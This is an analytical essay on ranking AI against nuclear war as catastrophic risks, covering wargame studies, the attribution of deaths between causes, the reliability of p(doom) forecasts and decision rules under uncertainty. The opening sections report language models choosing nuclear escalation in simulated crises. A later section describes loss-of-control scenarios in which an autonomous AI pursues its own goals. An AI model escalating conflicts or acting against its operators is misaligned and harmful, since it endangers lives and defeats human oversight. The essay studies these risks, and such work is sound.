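The game's rules probably raised these figures. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Once a model had chosen a nuclear action, a random accident could replace it with a more extreme one, and such accidents produced two of the three all-out wars. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the totals count these accidents as the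 models' choices. The scale also ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a game with only the threat could count as nuclear use.

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games like this provide evidence about language models but not about how people behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise calls the results a limited guide to real escalation.

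Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models chose either to use or to threaten to use them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between the studies arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use.

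The answers also change with details that have little to do with the danger of war. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about a crisis five times, and all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a board game in which launching a strike was always the winning move and only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

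Neither study gives the probability of a war. To estimate it, an analyst would also need to know how often such crises happen, how often leaders would consult a model and how often they would follow its advice. Payne made a similar distinction in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026): "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but models already advise human strategists. The simulations are better evidence that models can give bad advice than of how many deaths that advice would cause.

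### One war counted four ways

Suppose that during a crisis an AI system misreads sensor data, officers believe its warning and a president launches missiles. The war would not have happened without the AI error. In this invented example, such a war has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in the next 30 years and would kill 4 billion people, which makes 40 million expected deaths. Nuclear wars in which AI plays no part add 50 million expected deaths, and AI disasters that don't involve nuclear weapons add 60 million, for a total of 150 million.

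| Where the war caused by the AI error counts | Nuclear, millions of deaths | AI, millions of deaths | Sum | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear only | 90 | 60 | 150 | Nuclear |
| Under AI only | 50 | 100 | 150 | AI |
| In full under both | 90 | 100 | 190 | AI |
| Split by counterfactual contribution | 70 | 80 | 150 | AI |

A cause's counterfactual contribution is the harm that would not have happened without it. If an AI error started a nuclear war that killed 40 million people, preventing the error would have prevented all of those deaths, and so would abolishing nuclear weapons beforehand. The two contributions are equal, so each hazard is assigned half the deaths. This adds 20 million to both totals, so it can't change which hazard ranks first. Counting all 40 million deaths under both hazards doesn't change the order either.

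The split becomes unequal if some of these wars would have happened anyway, for instance because a human analyst would have made the same mistake. If that is true of half of them, the AI error adds 20 million deaths where nuclear weapons already exist and none where they don't. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. It assigns 10 million deaths to AI and 30 million to nuclear weapons, which puts nuclear weapons first, with 80 million deaths to AI's 70 million.

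Counting the war in full under both hazards gives a sum of 190 million deaths, although only 150 million are expected. The war's 40 million deaths are counted twice because the war needs both the weapons and the error, so the deaths "would not have happened without" either one. If the war also needed a political crisis, the same deaths would be counted three times, adding up to 120 million. The same test can also give too small a sum. If two false warnings arrive together and either is enough to start the war, removing just one would not prevent it, so the test attributes no deaths to either warning.

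### Choosing a rule

If an AI warning system's error starts a nuclear war, emergency planners can count the war under nuclear weapons, since their response doesn't depend on the cause. Britain's risk register likewise counts AI-assisted attacks under the type of attack, whereas the Lancet Commission counted AI-made bioweapons under AI. A regulator deciding whether to approve the warning system would want deaths from its errors counted under AI.

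Someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost should use the full contribution. A measure that reliably prevented the AI error would prevent 40 million expected deaths, even though the equal split attributes only 20 million to AI. But the benefits of two safeguards can't simply be added together. If taking missiles off alert would prevent the same war, adopting both measures would still prevent 40 million expected deaths, not 80 million.

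A split is most useful for a chart of shares that must add up to 100 per cent. An analyst has to apply the same rule to both hazards. Comparing AI's full contribution of 100 million deaths with only the 50 million from nuclear wars that don't involve AI would make AI look twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons, when nuclear weapons' full contribution is 90 million.

None of the four rules accounts for wars that AI prevents. Suppose AI also catches false alarms that would otherwise have caused 30 million expected deaths. Removing AI would then prevent 100 million deaths but allow 30 million others, a net saving of 70 million lives. That is less than the 90 million saved by removing nuclear weapons, so the order reverses again. Wars that never happened are hard to count, so a tally of AI's effects is likely to include more of its failures than its successes.

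### The case for a separate AI entry

If AI mostly changes older risks, a government could drop AI from its list of threats and raise its estimates for war, epidemics and cyberattacks instead. The main objection is that loss of control over AI doesn't fit under any older risk. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists contrasts a view of AI as a powerful but "normal technology" with one that expects it to become an "autonomous power". On the first view, people remain the main source of danger and AI makes them more capable, so the older entries can cover most of the harm. On the second, an AI system with its own goals could itself become a threat.

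The organisation takes both views seriously, and its claim that AI changes existing risks allows for AI to create a new one too. An autonomous system might kill people with a pathogen or by provoking a nuclear war, so a separate entry for loss of control would overlap with the existing ones unless analysts agreed on a boundary. They could count every disaster that results from a loss of control under the new entry, whatever weapon the AI system used. The case of the misread sensor data would stay under nuclear war, because the AI system failed at its task but did not act against its operators.

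This boundary would list loss of control separately without moving every AI-assisted attack into that entry, but it would also change the ranking. If loss of control accounts for 25 million of the 60 million expected deaths from AI disasters that don't involve nuclear weapons, and AI-assisted epidemics and cyberattacks account for the rest, the new entry would rank far below nuclear war, which has 90 million. A reader who took "loss of control" to mean "AI" would conclude that AI is a minor danger, although the expected deaths from AI would not have changed.

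## Whether unprecedented threats can be ranked at all

Any ranking of AI against nuclear war requires estimating the probability of something that has never happened. Some critics think nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough for governments to use them. If they are right, careful definitions and a fair division of deaths between the threats can make the comparison more orderly, but the probabilities in it will still be guesses.

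### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use forecasts of AI catastrophe to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, but they think a government owes an explanation to the people its restrictions affect. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory or showing a record of accuracy. They argue that none of these works for AI.

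Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Philip Tetlock defends the method even for unusual political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had done so before, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

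A good theory can make it possible to estimate a risk without past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics then gives a rough estimate of how large an asteroid must be to cause a catastrophe. But AI catastrophe depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no accepted theory covers either.

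Without precedents, ranking these threats depends on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The superforecasters' good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

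These objections are much stronger for extinction than for smaller disasters. Past epidemics are a reasonable reference class for how an engineered one might spread, and analysts can draw on records of past cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

### The dispute of September 2026

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic revived the argument when he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He was replying to a colleague who had resigned over the danger. Sky News reported that he considered the risk from present models low but worried about a future superintelligence. It also reported that a British politician, Darren Jones, cited his comments in a letter to the prime minister calling for a new AI treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against something close to this, because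 the public had a number but no account of how Hubinger had reached it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, replied that such figures are unscientific because they can be neither verified nor falsified, according to the Chinese portal Phoenix. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also called Hubinger's figure unscientific, but himself put the chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030 at 0 per cent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called the 10 per cent "a hunch with a percent sign" but misreported it as a forecast for 2030, which cut the time horizon by more than half.

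Other insiders' estimates vary widely. In *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, Wright (2026) lists 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 70 per cent from the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

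Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "p(doom)", or probability of doom, to mean the probability of extinction, while others include lesser catastrophes. Hubinger had earlier put "existential risk from AI" at around 80 per cent, according to Wright. His later figure does not necessarily contradict this, because it covered only deaths in the next ten years.

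Khlaaf is right that no single outcome can refute a forecast of 10 per cent, but the same is true of a 10 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Weather forecasters can test their forecasts because they make thousands of them, so the difficulty in testing forecasts of AI catastrophe is the lack of comparable cases.

### Why people give numbers anyway

One answer to the critics is that a decision about a risk implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of it by a tenth of its current level. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13 million, which puts the loss at about $10 quadrillion. The programme is then worth its cost if the current chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 100,000. A government that accepts these assumptions but rejects the programme is acting as though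 the chance were lower.

Sceptics of existential risk from AI make judgements about its likelihood too. When Sauvik Das told ABC News that the attention to existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood, he was assuming that it was unlikely.

A choice shows only whether the decision-maker's probability is above or below a threshold. If a restriction had the same effect as the programme but cost $10 trillion, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above about 1 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01 per cent and someone who puts it at 2 per cent should therefore agree on the programme but disagree about the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the restriction, because that decision depends on which of these figures is right.

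Another answer is that disagreements are easier to see when people state risks as numbers. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities for unique events partly because they can be useful for policy. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, has argued that policy debates already assume these risks are big enough to matter, and that a stated probability lets people see where they differ. By contrast, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, which doesn't tell readers whether he meant 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

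Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate any better. Their example is Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance of doom at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. They would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports using numbers, because without Khan's figure nobody would have known how differently she used the word.

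Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because a government that applied scientific standards to every danger would act late on some real ones. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything close to a consensus. Cotra worries about AI but has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share that worry, because scientific standards exist to let people with different starting beliefs agree.

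None of these answers shows that Hubinger's 10 per cent, or any other figure, is accurate.

### How many questions a test would need

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of rare dangers a 0.4 per cent chance and another gives each a 3 per cent chance, roughly the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, for extinction from AI by 2100. If one of the two forecasters is right, we can calculate how many resolved questions it would take to show which.

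Suppose one forecaster gives each danger a 3 per cent chance of happening and another gives each a 0.4 per cent chance. If *n* questions resolve and none of the dangers has happened, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by (0.996 / 0.97)ⁿ to 1. By mid-2025, 38 questions in the tournament had resolved. If all 38 had been about rare dangers like these, the ratio would be 2.7 to 1, and someone who began with equal confidence in both forecasters would now be 73 per cent confident in the lower one. The actual evidence was weaker, because most of the 38 questions were about other things.

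A more reliable test needs about 210 questions, and extinction from AI provides only one. Across the 210, the lower forecaster expects an average of 0.84 dangers to happen and the higher one expects 6.3. Suppose an observer sides with the higher forecaster if at least three happen, and otherwise with the lower one. The observer will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, whichever forecaster is right. The dangers must also be independent, and each needs a deadline that people will live to see.

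Narayanan and Kapoor use a different thought experiment and find that far more forecasts are needed. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the other gives the same probabilities but raises any below 1 per cent to 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster will have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is impossible to detect.

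That claim is too strong, because an overall score is a poor way to detect this fault. An analyst could instead examine only the events that the cautious forecaster put at exactly 1 per cent. In the thought experiment, these happen 0.5 per cent of the time on average, and checking a little over 3,000 of them would reveal the difference with about a 5 per cent chance of error. Since they make up a hundredth of all the questions, the forecaster would have to answer more than 300,000 in total, which an AI system might manage but no person could.

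*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that could supply some of the data. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock is helping to run, AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Their forecasts for the largest loss are less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. But accuracy about a thousand deaths may not carry over to 800 million, especially if the largest disasters come about in a different way.

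Forecasts that set a date for doom have failed before. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) recalls Paul Ehrlich's prediction that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and argues that the computer models of that decade gave similar fears an "illusory objectivity". Those failures are a reason to distrust precise-looking charts, but they are only weak evidence about AI because the causes are so different.

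### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst may correctly calculate a tiny probability from a mistaken argument. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

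P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The analyst's published figure is only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. If that figure is one in a million, but the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so further work on the original calculation would hardly improve the estimate.

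Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound changes large risk estimates less than small ones. Carlsmith's original estimate for AI was 5 per cent. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and the true risk in that case were 0.1 per cent, the total would be 3.5 per cent. If the true risk in that case were 20 per cent, the total would be 9.5 per cent. Both totals are within a factor of two of the original.

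The correction can therefore change a ranking that depends on one very small number. The superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for AI, partly because many expected people in remote places to survive. Suppose that, if they are wrong about this, half of the nuclear catastrophes they expected would end in extinction. The chance of extinction would then be 2 per cent. A reader who thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that they are wrong would rate the two risks about equal. But the reasoning about AI may also be mistaken, and allowing for that might raise the AI figure too. The forecasters may already have allowed for error in both estimates.

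Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can give the probability that it is wrong. The formula has the same limitation. It shows how much a doubt matters, but someone still has to guess how large the doubt should be.

### Whether nuclear estimates escape

Nuclear estimates can draw on some kinds of evidence that AI estimates lack. Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war is evidence against a high yearly chance of it, and physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion from past tests. The objections are therefore weaker for a single nuclear strike than for loss of control over AI.

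The objections to estimates of AI risk apply almost fully to estimates of whether a leader will launch nuclear weapons and whether a nuclear war would cause extinction. No accepted theory predicts what a leader will do in a crisis, and nobody has a record of correctly forecasting when deterrence will fail. Masley (2026) observes in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much* that nuclear deterrence theory and forecasts of war with China fail the same test of falsifiability as claims about AI. Masley takes this as a reason to use untestable reasoning in both fields, though a stricter reader could reject it in both. Rejecting only the AI figures would be inconsistent if the ranking's nuclear figure also estimates the risk of extinction.

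Khlaaf proposes a different standard, the risk assessment that engineers developed for nuclear power. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report that the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to accepted everyday risks. They argue that experts should estimate the risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept, but that AI companies have taken over both jobs.

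This is a good argument about who should decide, but applying a limit requires a probability to compare with it. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI over 78 years works out to an average of about 49 deaths a year per million people, roughly half of Starr's limit. The AI experts' 3 per cent works out to about 385, nearly four times the limit, and Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade works out to 10,000. Component failure rates support probability estimates for reactors, but not for the decisive steps of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Starr's limit also concerns the risk to each individual, whereas many people consider it far worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately.

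### Comparing two ranges

An analyst who distrusts single figures can give a range for each hazard and estimate the probability that one risk exceeds the other. A log-normal distribution suits a quantity known only to within some factor, because the logarithm of the quantity then follows a bell curve. The ranges below are invented and cover the chance, over ten years, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

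| Hazard | Median | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.4% | 0.1–1.6% | 0.6% |
| AI | 0.2% | 0.01–4% | About 1% |

The nuclear range extends a factor of 4 either side of its median and the AI range a factor of 20. To get the spread *s* of each logarithm, the analyst divides the natural logarithm of the factor by 1.645, which gives 0.84 for nuclear war and 1.82 for AI. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability that nuclear war is the greater risk is the area of the bell curve below

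ln(0.4 / 0.2) / √(0.84² + 1.82²) = 0.35

This area is about 64 per cent, so nuclear war is more likely than not to be the greater risk, though that probability is too low to justify confidence.

However, AI has the higher average. For a log-normal distribution, the average is the median multiplied by e^(*s*²/2), so a wider range raises it. About 70 per cent of the AI average comes from the highest tenth of possible values. If the analyst narrowed the AI range to a factor of 10 either way, the AI average would fall to 0.53 per cent, below the nuclear average of 0.57 per cent, and nuclear war would rank first by both median and average.

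Forecasters disagree about how to summarise a range of estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Readers discussing the paper debated whether to use simple or geometric averages. The geometric average of a log-normal range is its median, so in the example above nuclear war ranks first with one kind of average and AI with the other.

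As with survey answers, the simple average suits a decision-maker, because a chance equally likely to be 0 or 4 per cent justifies the same bets as a chance known to be 2 per cent. The median is a better guide to which risk will probably prove greater once people know more. One risk can therefore be "probably greater" even when the other is more likely to happen.

### When one curve dominates

One hazard dominates another if its exceedance curve is never lower than the other's and is higher at some level of harm. Anyone who thinks more deaths are worse than fewer should then rank it higher, however much extra weight they put on extinction.

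In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimates for the biggest engineered pandemic were 30 per cent for a million deaths, 10 per cent for a billion deaths and 2 per cent for extinction. The medians for nuclear war were 30, 10 and 1 per cent, so the pandemic dominates nuclear war, being at least as likely at every level and more likely at one. Among the six hazards compared earlier, one dominates the other in eight of the 15 possible pairs. None of these eight includes AI, because respondents thought it the least likely of the six to kill a million people and the most likely to kill everyone.

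In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median forecasts for 2100 put the risk from AI above the risk from nuclear weapons at both severity thresholds they judged. The superforecasters' ranking of the two risks reversed from one threshold to the other.

Analysts can also draw each curve as a band to show their uncertainty. If one band lies entirely above the other at every level of harm, the order holds for every estimate within the bands. The bands for AI and nuclear war are wide and would probably overlap, but the overlap would show at which levels of harm better evidence might settle the order.

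### Decisions that survive disagreement

A government can sometimes make a good choice without ranking threats. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, so a policy should help in that case too. Robust decision making, a method developed by RAND researchers, tests whether a policy helps in both cases.

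Analysts start with a few possible policies and use a computer to test each under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, then revise the policy to handle them or add a new one. Officials wait until the end to consider how plausible the remaining failures are, so they can concentrate on the few uncertainties that affect the choice instead of first agreeing on a probability for everything.

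Minimax regret is a simpler rule for choosing among policies without probabilities. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this invented example, a government divides a fixed budget between the two hazards, and spending half the budget on either hazard achieves three quarters of what spending all of it would. The middle columns give expected deaths prevented, in millions.

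| Where the money goes | If the AI danger is large | If it is small | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| All to nuclear | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Half to each | 90 | 16.5 | 10 |

Splitting the money has the smallest maximum regret. Anyone who puts the chance of a large AI danger between about 5 and 59 per cent should also expect a split to prevent the most deaths. Two officials at opposite ends of that range would disagree about which hazard is worse but could still agree to split the budget.

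The rule's result depends heavily on which possibilities the analyst includes. If the table had another column in which the AI danger was ten times as large, spending everything on AI would prevent 1 billion deaths and splitting the money would prevent 765 million. The regret of splitting would rise to 235 million, and the rule would now favor spending everything on AI, even if the new possibility was extremely unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar problem with expected value, where a large enough harm can dominate a decision at almost any probability, and compare it to Pascal's wager. Avoiding probabilities makes this problem worse, because the analyst can reduce the influence of an extreme case only by leaving it out.

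A threshold is another way to act without an exact figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. A government that accepts this need only decide whether the chance is at least 1 per cent. But if both AI and nuclear war pass the threshold, the argument supports work on both and doesn't rank them.

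### The greatest risk and the next dollar

Even a correct ranking of risks may give the wrong order of priorities, because the value of extra spending depends on how much risk it removes, not on the total risk. An asteroid that nobody could deflect might be a serious danger, but spending on deflecting it might still be a poor use of a defence budget.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 5 per cent and the chance of an equally deadly AI catastrophe is 2 per cent. Suppose also that governments spend $10 billion a year on reducing the nuclear risk and $1 billion on reducing the AI risk, and that each doubling of spending cuts the corresponding risk by a tenth. Another $1 billion would double the AI budget and lower that risk by 0.2 percentage points. The same amount would increase the nuclear budget by only a tenth and lower that risk by about 0.07 points.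 The money is therefore better spent on AI, even though a nuclear catastrophe is two and a half times as likely.

The advantage shrinks as AI spending grows. Once that spending reaches about $3.3 billion, an extra dollar reduces the risk from either hazard by the same amount. The order of priorities can therefore change even if the order of risks stays the same. Priorities would also change if AI safety turned out to be so difficult that doubling the budget achieved almost nothing.

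Harford describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. Even if their forecast was right, they couldn't use it to decide whether to make mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government can't use the total probability of an AI catastrophe to decide whether to pay for tests of new models, defences against epidemics or better control of AI agents.

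Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that what a policy achieves can be hard to measure. Asteroids have a clear baseline, the risk if no one acts, because people don't cause them. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened Earth, the overall risk would be close to zero, but only as long as they kept doing so. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to make them useful. The reader concluded that this makes probabilities of AI catastrophe useless for policy.

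Choosing a policy requires comparing two plausible futures, with and without a particular measure. An official considering compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders can compare it with the screening that companies would do anyway, and doesn't need to imagine a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.
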